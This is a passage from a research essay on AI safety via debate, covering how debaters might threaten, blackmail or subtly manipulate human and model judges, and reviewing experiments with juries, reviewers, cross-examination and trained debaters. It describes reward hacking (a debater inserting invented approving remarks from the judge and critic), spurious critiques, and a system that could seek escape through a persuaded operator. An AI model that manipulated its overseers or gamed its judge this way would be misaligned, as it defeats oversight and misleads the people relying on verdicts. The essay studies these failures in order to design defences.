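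Debaters can also face a fixed judge repeatedly, so a wording that works once will keep working until someone notices. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data, and that a wider gap between them could lead to qualitatively different failures. I expect a frozen judge used for training to be harder to blackmail than a person but easier to trick. It also does not protect the person who later reads a debate and has to act on it.

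### Isolating the judge

Cohen's main worry about debate is that either side could win by persuading the operator to run a program that seizes control of the world and then picks the winner in the operator's place. Having a rival debater doesn't reassure him much if both are pushing in dangerous directions. He compares them to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their shots may collide for a while, but one of them will probably score eventually.

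His solution is to put the human moderator in a sealed room and end the debate when she leaves. Any code she runs after leaving can't affect the result, so a debater that cares only about the result has no reason to make her run it.

The room gives weaker protection against blackmail. Bob can't publish anything until the debate is over, and by then publishing gains him nothing. But he still wins if the judge believes he will publish her emails, and she can't call anyone from inside the room to check whether he has them. Cohen acknowledged in the 2019 discussion that his design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. He chose the title *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* because he had formally shown only that the agent is unambitious. His proof also covers a single agent, not a pair of debaters.

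The designer has to decide what happens to the rewards if the judge leaves. Wei Dai, a commenter on the 2019 post, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the system will say no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital stops giving it reward. In a debate, by contrast, if both sides get 0 when the judge leaves, a debater who expects to lose has an incentive to frighten the judge into leaving. A separate reviewer could make that debater forfeit, so isolation works better when combined with a reviewer.

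The first reply to Cohen's 2020 post, apparently by Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, objected that safety isn't enough, because if a confined debate produces much worse answers than an unconfined malicious system can, people can't use those answers to protect themselves from such systems. He had made a related point about the 2019 design, which rewards answers that look good to a human instead of answers that are good. Cohen replied that a leading project might be months ahead of its competitors, and during that time careful control of its own system could keep people safe.

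This disagreement is mostly about whether debate can help in a race between AI developers. For the narrower purpose of discouraging blackmail, a sealed room seems to add little burden, since judges already spend their time during training reading transcripts. The main drawback is that they can't look anything up.

### Juries

A designer can also ask several people for a verdict. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce the problem. The paper leaves open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI models.

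Carro and colleagues tested these questions in their October 2026 comparison of human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects such as nuclear fusion and mirror life. The debaters argued over each pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn. Each of the 507 human participants took part in one condition, and roughly half started with a mistaken belief about the general subject. The AI judges made more than 75,000 decisions, and the researchers used instructions to give many of them a correct or mistaken starting belief.

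In the human groups, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In the mixed groups, one person talked with two AI models, each of which argued for one of the statements. The voting results come from combining individual verdicts afterwards.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
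| People, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People, group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People, discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of one AI model, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Three copies of one AI model, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Seven copies of one AI model, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven varied AI judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

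Only three of these changes were statistically significant: the gains from debate in the two human voting rows, and the gain from discussion among seven varied AI judges.

The debate, rather than the voting, probably accounts for most of the improvement in the human voting figures. Individual verdicts in the pooled debate and discussion data were right about 61% of the time. Majority voting raised that by roughly one percentage point, and weighting votes by confidence raised it by about four. Going from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference.

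Discussion among copies of the same model could reduce accuracy. When Carro and colleagues required three copies to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, and those in the majority 5.1%. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer more often (16.5%) than minority judges who were wrong adopted it (8.6%). In varied panels of seven, minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer less often (11.1%) than those who were wrong adopted it (27.8%).

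This is decent evidence that varied AI judges correct each other better than copies do. But the varied judges differed in both their underlying model and the demographic persona they were told to adopt, so it isn't clear which mattered. The study also didn't test voting among varied judges. The debaters argued for assigned statements and weren't trained against these juries, so the results describe ordinary arguments, not ones a debater found by searching for the jury's weaknesses.

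### A threat addressed to every juror

Juries help most when their members make mistakes independently. If seven jurors are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 71% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to threats. If each juror independently has a 30% chance of giving in, a majority gives in only 13% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance, a majority gives in 71% of the time, so the jury is easier to coerce than a single judge would be.

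Independence among jurors is also less plausible for threats than for ordinary mistakes. All seven jurors read the same sentence, and if it convinces one of them that Bob is dangerous, it will probably affect the rest. How widely the effect spreads depends on the threat. Blackmail over one juror's emails gives Bob no hold over the other six, but a remark that future AI systems will remember how people ruled applies to everyone, including jurors chosen for their different backgrounds. Variety in what jurors have to lose may therefore matter more here than variety in how they reason, and an AI judge with no private life could be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

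Secret ballots can also help. If Bob can't see who voted against him, he can't single anyone out for punishment and has to tie the threat to the overall verdict, which one juror's vote often doesn't change. If the other six are each equally likely to vote either way, hers decides the outcome only 31% of the time. This reduces what she gains by giving in, but it also reduces the effect of her honest vote on the verdict by the same proportion. Secrecy therefore helps her resist the threat only if she has a separate reason to vote honestly, such as self-respect or payment for her own accuracy.

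A majority vote also seems like the wrong rule for deciding whether a threat took place. If any one juror could trigger a forfeit with a secret flag, and each threatened juror independently stayed silent with probability 60%, all seven would stay silent less than 3% of the time. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each juror independently flags 1% of honest debates by mistake, the jury flags about 7%. Extra jurors don't help with a threat that frightens every juror into silence. If a fifth of threats are like this, at least a fifth will go unpunished, however large the jury. An outside reviewer would still catch some of those.

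For the same reason, jurors should probably flag threats before they talk to each other. In the October study, AIs in the minority gave way to the majority on plain questions of fact, even though they had nothing to fear from holding out. Holding out would be harder for a juror who wants to report a threat while six frightened colleagues ask her not to.

### What no training penalty reaches

A training penalty is applied after the debate, when some of the harm may already have been done. Bob could publish one email in his second turn to show that he has the rest. The judge could run a program he gave her. Even an empty threat can make her lose a night's sleep. A forfeit makes such behaviour rarer in later debates but doesn't undo the harm. To prevent the first incident, developers have to take away whatever the debaters could use to carry out a threat, including information about the judge.

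Penalties also do little to deter a system that expects to escape further training. Suppose a system with aims outside the debate thinks a threat has a 1% chance of freeing it, and that it would lose 3 points of reward through the forfeit and the fine if the threat failed. The threat is worth making if the system values freedom at more than 297 points. Doubling the loss doubles that figure, but nobody knows how much the system values its freedom, and it may not care about the points at all.

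Isolating the judge doesn't solve this problem either, because she eventually leaves the room. In the 2019 discussion, Dai worried that an operator might come out with bad but extremely persuasive ideas and spread them. Cohen thought such a disaster unlikely, since nothing in the system's reward favours effects outside the room. That answer is reasonable for a system that cares only about its reward, but one with other aims could treat the verdict as unimportant and use the debate to persuade the judge to act on its behalf after she leaves.

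## Detecting manipulation and handling false accusations

To punish manipulation, a developer has to determine whether a particular turn broke a rule, since that decides who forfeits. Knowing whether something other than the truth tends to win debates is also useful, but it requires a different kind of measurement.

A mistake about a single turn either punishes an honest debater or leaves a guilty one unpunished, and both kinds of mistake raise the fine needed for deterrence. A measure of whole debates isn't used to punish anyone, so it can be cruder, and it may detect tactics that no rule covers yet. Checking single turns and measuring whole debates can also give different results. If Alice and Bob both threaten the judge in every debate, the threats may cancel out and leave the verdicts accurate. If Bob spreads the pressure over six reasonable sentences, the verdicts get worse even though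 no turn breaks a rule.

### Deciding whether a turn broke the rule

The rival debater can detect manipulation with the least extra work, since it already reads every turn, and it usually knows the subject better than the judge does. But it gains if the judge believes its accusation, whether or not the accusation is true. An accusation is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, though it can help someone decide where to look.

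The judge gains nothing by convicting Bob, and she may be the only person who can recognise a threat that depends on her own past, such as the remark about the Harrogate conference. However, she may be too frightened to rule against an open threat and may not notice a milder tactic. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, only 11% of participants could name the type of tactic in the debate they had just read.

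A separate classifier (a model that labels each turn) can read everything and can't be blackmailed over its emails. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations with chat models, has rules for labelling 15 strategies. Its rule for false urgency covers phrases such as "must act immediately" that leave the user no time to reflect or cross-check. A classifier that relied mainly on wording would probably flag Bob for writing that a restart today would be disastrous, even if the relief valve is about to stick.

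Other rules in the benchmark compare the model's private reasoning with what it tells the user. A turn counts as fabrication if the model has no solid evidence in its reasoning but states specific false data. It counts as a form of sycophancy if the model privately recognises that the user is wrong but agrees with them. These tests are more precise than any a judge could apply to the visible text, but they work only if the developer can read the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

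Classifiers are also less useful than their accuracy suggests when violations are rare. Suppose one turn in 1,000 contains a threat, and a classifier catches 90% of threats while wrongly flagging 1% of other turns. About 11 of every 12 turns it flags will be innocent. Its flags are good enough for choosing which turns a human should review, but far too unreliable for imposing fines automatically.

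The remaining option is to hold a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly in the first. Kovařík and Carey suggest this to counter stalling, manipulation, collusion and selective evidence, but they warn that the second debate may sometimes be harder to judge than the original question.

If Alice complains that Bob's descriptions of burned workers were manipulative, the judge must again decide how dangerous the boiler is, and also how much fear would be reasonable. Bob can manipulate the judge in this second debate too, and a third debate about the fairness of the second would have the same problem.

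When a threat is open, the second debate is much easier than the first, but there's little reason to hold it because a reviewer could settle the question in a minute. The procedure seems most useful for intermediate cases, such as an aside whose relevance depends on one or two checkable facts. The second debate should also have a new judge, because a judge who was too frightened to report the threat will be just as frightened when asked to rule on it.

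### How a debater learns to accuse falsely

Suppose Bob is losing and, in one of many sampled replies, happens to claim falsely that Alice has threatened the judge. The judge believes him and he wins. Training compares that reply with the other samples and makes it more likely, just as it would if the accusation had been true. If this happens often enough, Bob learns to accuse Alice whenever his case is weak.

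Something similar has already happened with ordinary criticism. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge through spurious critiques. Debaters have the same incentive to make false accusations of misconduct, which may be harder to check than an algebra mistake.

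A simple remedy for false accusations is to require the accuser to quote the offending words and name the rule they break. If Bob accuses Alice, a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript, so he can't invent a threat. But he could still quote "the boiler could burst" as intimidation, or quote "I'll publish your emails" without showing that Alice was repeating his own words. Whoever decides should therefore see the surrounding paragraph. Because some pressure is spread over several turns, the rule should also let an accuser quote several sentences together, although this makes it easier to present harmless sentences as a pattern.

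Designers can also charge for accusations that fail. Say Bob has a chance w of winning honestly, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. The judge upholds a baseless accusation with probability b, which gives Bob the win. Otherwise he pays a cost k and the debate carries on. A baseless accusation is then unprofitable when

k > 2b(1 − w) / (1 − b).

If Bob has a 10% chance of winning and the judge upholds 5% of baseless accusations, a cost of about 0.1 is enough. If Bob also collects a fine of 2 from Alice whenever he succeeds, the cost has to exceed 0.2, and for a fine of 14.2 it has to exceed about 0.84. (These figures, like the others in this calculation, are only illustrative.)

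The penalty for a rejected accusation can't be too high either, or honest debaters will stop reporting real threats. Suppose Bob's threat has cut Alice's chance of winning to 10%, and the judge upholds half of all genuine accusations. Alice gains by accusing him as long as the penalty is below 1.8, which leaves the designer a wide range. But if the tactic is so subtle that the judge upholds only 6% of genuine accusations, the penalty has to be between about 0.095 and 0.115. If the judge upholds genuine and baseless accusations equally often, no penalty can deter the baseless ones without also deterring the genuine ones.

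Even a failed accusation might leave the judge a little suspicious of Alice. If that suspicion raises Bob's chance of winning by five percentage points, the penalty needed to deter him roughly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

Independent review avoids this because the judge never hears the accusation. Bob sends his quotations to a reviewer, who rules on them without knowing which side is ahead. Requiring two reviewers to agree would cut false convictions much more than true ones. If each wrongly upholds 5% of baseless accusations and correctly upholds half of genuine ones, and their errors are independent, both uphold 0.25% of baseless accusations and 25% of genuine ones. That looks worthwhile when the fine is large, even though three quarters of the genuine threats that are reported go unpunished.

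Review seems the most valuable remedy, and quoting takes so little effort that there is hardly any reason to oppose it. A penalty for failed accusations is worth adding once someone has measured how often the reviewers are wrong.

### A version with a fixed verifier

Researchers have tried a reward scheme of this kind outside debate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train an AI agent together with a monitor that looks for deception in everything the agent did, including steps that the agent's usual evaluator doesn't see. A fixed verifier then checks the monitor's claim. The monitor receives:

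- +c if it correctly exposes deception for which the record contains evidence;
- 0 if it correctly reports that it found none;
- −c if it makes a fabricated, unsupported or flawed accusation, or misses deception that is there.

The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus a constant times the monitor's score. A false accusation that the verifier rejects lowers the monitor's score and so raises the agent's reward, much like awarding costs to someone who was wrongly sued. As written, the formula would also reward the agent for deception that the monitor missed, so the scheme needs a monitor that misses very little.

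Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, and a penalty large enough to outweigh the gains from deception, the monitor reports correctly and the agent doesn't deceive at any equilibrium of the game. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its average score for any given claim is always off by less than c/2. When the agent is innocent, a correct report should earn 0 and a false accusation −c, so even if errors lower the first score and raise the second, each by less than c/2, the correct report still earns more.

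A false accusation that the verifier upholds earns +c instead of −c, so to stay within the limit the verifier must uphold each false accusation less than a quarter of the time. This requirement applies to the worst case, not the average. A verifier that upholds 5% of false accusations overall could still uphold one particular wording 60% of the time, and training would reward the monitor for finding that wording.

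The experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues report that their method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative in a role-playing task, and that the gains persisted when the monitor was notably weaker than the agent. This is encouraging evidence for rewarding accusers for being right instead of merely persuasive. However, the result concerns deception, and the monitor lacked a rival debater's extra reason to accuse, since it wasn't competing with the agent to have its own answer accepted.

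### Cross-examination and the guessing problem

A debater can defend a veiled threat by giving it a new meaning. If Alice calls Bob's remark about the judge's browsing history a threat, he can say it was friendly advice. If she then objects that such advice is irrelevant to a debate about boilers, he can hint that the matter is serious.

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran into an innocent-looking version of this in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters used ambiguous terms and picked whichever meaning suited the objection. In one of the team's simplified examples, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each half looks right under some reading of "between", but there are only four primes because the debater has counted 5 twice.

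Their remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, for example "Does 'between 5 and 10' include 5?" The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't adjust its answer. If it says no, the second half is false, and if it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the total doesn't follow. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the inconsistency.

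The same question-and-copy method could help with deniable threats such as the Harrogate aside. If a copy of Bob couldn't explain what the remark had to do with the boiler, that would be fairly strong evidence that the remark had another purpose.

People can't copy themselves, so the team proposed an untested version for pairs. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge him. Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice and her partner win the debate.

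A commenter pointed out that when the answers are the same, or differ only in style, Alice's partner can only guess, and will be right half the time. Any team that expects to win less than half the time should therefore issue a challenge immediately, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. For a team with a 10% chance of winning on the merits, a baseless challenge raises that chance to 50%, or to 55% if a wrong guess carries no penalty. A second commenter agreed that this was a fatal flaw and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

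The second commenter suggested that Alice instead ask a yes-or-no question and win only if Bob and his partner disagree. The commenter admitted that Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would answer differently. A reply pointed out that Bob and his partner could answer "yes" every time.

Because designers can make as many copies of an AI debater as they like, they could also require Alice to tell the answers apart five times in a row. Guessing succeeds only 3% of the time, so a debater with a 10% chance of winning would no longer bother to guess. But if Bob really is shifting his meaning, and Alice can tell the answers apart 80% of the time, she passes all five tests only about 33% of the time.

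A losing debater benefits from making a baseless challenge, including a false accusation of threats, whenever the challenge is more likely to succeed than the debater is to win the debate. A second debate about whether the first was fair easily creates this incentive. If its judge is right 70% of the time, a baseless complaint succeeds 30% of the time, which is three times Bob's 10% chance of winning honestly.

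### Checking whether the truth is winning

The most direct way to check whole debates is to include questions with known answers and see how often the judge gets them right. Developers can do this with code they can test or mathematics problems that have a reference solution. Kenton and colleagues use the correlation between verdicts and correct answers, which depends less than accuracy does on how many of the solutions are right.

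Checking verdicts against known answers is much better at detecting a common tactic than a rare one. If threats turn 2% of verdicts from right to wrong, accuracy might fall from 80% to 78%. In a sample of 1,000 debates, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so nobody could be confident that accuracy had changed. A threat that produces the right verdict doesn't lower accuracy. Debaters may also behave differently on questions that look like tests, and results on mathematics may not carry over to questions where nobody can look up the answer.

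Exams test the judge's understanding rather than her verdict. Kovařík and Carey borrow researcher Stuart Armstrong's idea of measuring how much a discussion changes a person's ability to pass an exam on its subject. Before and after the boiler debate, the judge might answer questions such as what happens to the pressure if the relief valve sticks. If Bob won with good arguments, she should have learned something, whereas she probably wouldn't have learned much from threats.

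Testing a judge on the subject of the debate may be unusually good at revealing threats, because a threat can change what she says without changing what she believes. If her exam answers imply that a maintenance plan is sound but she rules that it isn't, somebody should ask her why, preferably in private. An exam wouldn't catch misleading arguments, which would distort both her answers and her verdict. Writing a useful exam also requires somebody who already understands the subject.

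Developers can also ask the judge how confident she is after every turn. A large swing after the last statement is suspicious, since the other side had no chance to reply. Kovařík and Carey describe an extreme case in which each new argument surprises the judge so much that she always sides, very confidently, with whoever spoke most recently. But a single large swing may be reasonable, as when a debater finally mentions that a passport won't arrive in time. Developers learn more by checking across many debates whether late swings are larger than earlier ones, or more often wrong on questions with known answers.

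### What speaking last reveals

A more precise version of this check is to run the same debate in both speaking orders. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, where debaters can only state true facts, the difference between the two results sets a lower bound on how wrong the debate can be.

Suppose a boiler is dangerous if the plant has replaced only one of two parts, the pump or the valve, because old and new parts don't match. Each part is new in 10% of plants, independently. At this plant both are new, so the correct probability of a mismatch is 0. Bob wants the judge to think a mismatch is likely, and Alice wants her to think it's unlikely. Each can state one fact. They both know everything about the plant, while the judge knows only the general figures and updates correctly on what she hears.

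She begins with an 18% probability that exactly one part is new. Hearing that one part is new would raise this to 90%, since the other is probably old. Hearing that both are new would lower it to 0.

If Bob speaks last, he gets the result he wants. If Alice opens with something irrelevant, he moves the judge to 90% by mentioning the new pump. If she mentions the pump herself, he talks about something else and the judge stays at 90%. She can't mention both parts because she has only one turn.

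If Alice speaks last, Bob can't mention the pump, because she would reply that the valve is new too and the judge's estimate would drop to 0%. So both say something irrelevant, and the judge's estimate stays at 18%.

The judge's final belief is therefore 0.90 or 0.18, depending only on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey show that any answer between those two numbers is an optimal one for a debater to give. If Alice answers 0.18 and Bob 0.90, whoever speaks last earns 0.72, which is the distance between their answers. (A debater's score is the opponent's distance from the judge's final belief minus its own.)

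Suppose the developer doesn't know about the parts and sees only that reversing the order moved the judge by 0.72. At least one of the two end points must be 0.36 or more from the truth, and a debater could have won with that answer, so the worst-case error is at least half the gap. In this example the worst-case error is much larger, because the truth is 0 and the debate could end with 0.90 as the winning answer. If each debater had a second turn, Alice could reveal both parts, and the difference between the two orders would disappear.

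Developers should compare the judge's beliefs as well as the debaters' rewards. If both debaters had answered 0.5, each would earn 0 in either order, so the rewards would show no sign of the problem.

A small difference between the speaking orders doesn't show that a debate is working. Kovařík and Carey give an example in which the right answer depends on several conditions all holding, and the honest debater runs out of turns with one condition left. The judge can then be as wrong as possible, whoever speaks last. The measure also misses threats that work equally well in the opening and final turns, and is most likely to detect those that depend on the rival having no reply.

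In practice the advantage may also go to the first speaker. Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring and framing might cause this in realistic debates, and there's now some evidence that it happens.

### Testing deliberate tactics on human judges

The evidence comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the October 2026 experiment on milder manipulation. Liu and colleagues built 68 debates from four detective stories. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, which applied each of four tactics to each side in two versions. Both sides gave one speech in each of three stages: setting the scene, arguing for a suspect, and rebutting the other side. The debaters could interpret evidence differently but were instructed not to invent any.

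The researchers kept an altered debate only if the tactic swayed at least one of six AI judges and the debate moved none of them the other way. They excluded 31 of the 400 participants for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast. They had registered their main hypothesis in advance.

The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a tactic, and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Half of that difference is roughly the overall effect of 8.6 percentage points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.002). The estimates for individual tactics were close together:

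| Tactic | Shift towards the manipulating side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring on early information | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacious reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The study supports the claim that tactics of this general kind work, but every interval includes zero, so it doesn't show which of them do. This table doesn't justify a rule that bans padding but ignores jargon.

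Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This large difference is in the opposite direction from the last-speaker advantage in the boiler example. But Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and some of the gap may be because one pair was easier. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the stories.

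Judges' explanations of their verdicts could help reviewers choose which debates to check. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Focusing on physical evidence may help people judge correctly, or careful readers may be more likely to do both. Either way, a reviewer with limited time might start with verdicts whose explanations mention no physical evidence. Liu and colleagues also suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they rule, but they haven't tested this.

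The researchers told a model to use these tactics, so the experiment doesn't show which ones a debater would learn. But since even attentive readers with money at stake usually couldn't identify them, rules that rely on the judge to report mild manipulation will probably miss most of it.

### When a model judge takes the accuser's word

Nobody in that experiment warned the judges about the tactics. Model judges in other experiments had a critic to point out problems, but some trusted it too readily.

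In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of transcripts to see whether model judges that reached correct verdicts had checked the solution, for instance by working through it again, or had just summarised what the debaters said. The ranges below cover debates and consultancies, with and without later speeches.

| Debater and judge | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
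|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the bottom two pairings, adding a critic made the judge check less and treat the critic's claims as testimony to summarise. These were also the pairings where debate did not significantly improve on consultancy. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, though, that with only five pairings it's hard to separate the effect of checking from the effects of other differences between strong and weak models.

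Even the judges that appeared to check may have deferred to the critic more than these figures suggest. In a later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared the judges' recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge labelled correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong for Qwen3.5-35B, and from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B. They concluded that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping", although the prompt told the judges to verify the solution themselves.

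Some of the drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, because critics tend to make mistakes on hard ones, where the judge would do worse anyway. Still, Qwen3.5-35B had one of the best checking rates in the table. This may be because the rates cover only correct verdicts, so they give little information about what the judge did when the critic misled it.

Rubber-stamping did little harm in these experiments because the critics were mostly trustworthy. They could agree with the proposer, they hadn't been trained to win, and they erred mainly by endorsing wrong answers rather than inventing objections. One commenter said the setup sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. A debater rewarded for successful accusations is a very different critic. A judge that defers to it would uphold true and false accusations at nearly the same rate, and no penalty for failed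 accusations can fix that.

The risk is probably smaller for accusations of open threats than for accusations that take some work to check, such as a claim that Bob's accident figures are unrepresentative.

Before training starts, developers can measure how well the judge distinguishes true accusations from false ones. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. A similar test for accusations would add false ones to a few hundred clean transcripts and true ones to transcripts that contain real violations, then compare how often the judge upholds each. Developers would need to repeat the test during training, because the debaters will keep finding new wordings that the judge believes.

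## What happened when debaters were trained under penalties

Several research groups have trained debaters, and the most thorough of these experiments penalized long critiques and badly formatted output. No published experiment appears to have penalized a debater for threatening or blackmailing a judge. The results so far therefore concern wordiness and spurious criticism, which are much milder ways of exploiting a judge, but they do show how a trained debater responds when a tactic that earned reward is penalized.

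### The judge with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published this experiment in August 2026. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The task was a private set of mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The debater began slightly below that level and soon rose above it, so for most of the training a weaker model was overseeing a stronger one.

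In the debate runs, Alice's reward was r, her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's was 1 − r. The baseline had no Bob, and the judge voted on Alice's solution alone. The researchers also trained Alice with a program that checked her answer against the correct one, which gives a rough ceiling for what a judge could achieve. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

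They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). To calculate it, count the right solutions that the judge accepts (TP), the wrong ones it rejects (TN), the wrong ones it accepts (FP) and the right ones it rejects (FN). Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

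Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, 70 of them right. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.69. Later in training, she still gets 70 right, but the judge now accepts 68 right ones and 21 wrong ones. The MCC has fallen to 0.40, while her win rate has risen from 69% to 89%. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking, because it means the judge is getting worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

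| Reward for Alice | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. But the original gap was under five points, and the comparison rests on only a few runs. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

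The bigger difference came after the peak. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training. Some of the stability might come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

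Without a critic, Alice learned to include remarks in the voice of the judge or Bob in her solutions. About 90% of her solutions included them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss adds letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and Alice had to count the possible orders in which the secretary types the remaining letters after lunch. She answered 128 and added invented remarks in which Bob could find no flaws and the judge approved. The real judge accepted her answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed the last letter before lunch or might receive it partway through the afternoon.

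When Bob was there to object, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues also matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

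### What the word limit prevented

Accuracy collapsed when Bob's long critiques dominated the early runs, according to the summary by Kenton and colleagues. This makes sense because if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward is close to zero for both right and wrong solutions, which gives almost no training signal.

The deduction for excess words reduced the reward for long critiques. For example, suppose a 100-word critique wins Bob 25% of the votes and a 500-word critique wins him 95%. The extra 400 words add 0.7 to his reward. If the limit is 100 words, a deduction of more than 0.00175 per excess word leaves him with less reward for the longer critique than for the shorter one.

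Because a program catches every breach, the penalty doesn't have to make up for missed violations. A critic that drifts towards long critiques also incurs the penalty in debate after debate, and cutting even ten words slightly raises its reward. A rare threat that usually goes undetected provides far less training signal. When Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained debaters, unwanted deference faded more slowly when the judge penalised it less often, which is consistent with this.

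But the word limit restricted only length. Bob turned to bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge rule against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". With a 150-word limit, he was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy held up. The judge's instructions already told it to ignore persuasive language and warned that Bob would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

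Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the judge punish a debater for misleading it, but those instructions didn't tell the judge to do this. Bob lost votes if a bad critique failed to convince the judge, but he received no extra penalty for writing it. The experiment therefore didn't test the 2018 proposal, even for ordinary misleading arguments.

A word limit can also keep out good arguments, though 100 words are often enough. In one transcript that Kenton and colleagues published, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots. Bob pointed out in a few sentences that at her minimum the equation has only one real root, and the judge ruled against her. An error that takes a page of algebra to explain would be much harder to expose within the limit.

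It remains unclear how much the word limit hindered Bob's explanations. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, which suggests that Bob lost little by having 50 words instead of 150. But a 1,000-word limit would have let him both explain more and pad more, so accuracy alone couldn't show what the shorter limits had kept him from saying. Competition mathematics may also suit short arguments, since a single wrong step often settles whether the answer is right.

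The format rules carried harsher penalties. Besides the −1 for malformed reasoning, Alice received a negative reward if she didn't mark her final answer properly. A player can easily meet both requirements without arguing any differently.

A penalty meant to help the judge can make the solutions worse. In a separate test without a critic, the researchers gave Alice a more demanding format, with numbered steps and a character limit on each, and deducted reward for violations. They hoped the judge would find short steps easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics.

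### Penalties and constant-sum rewards

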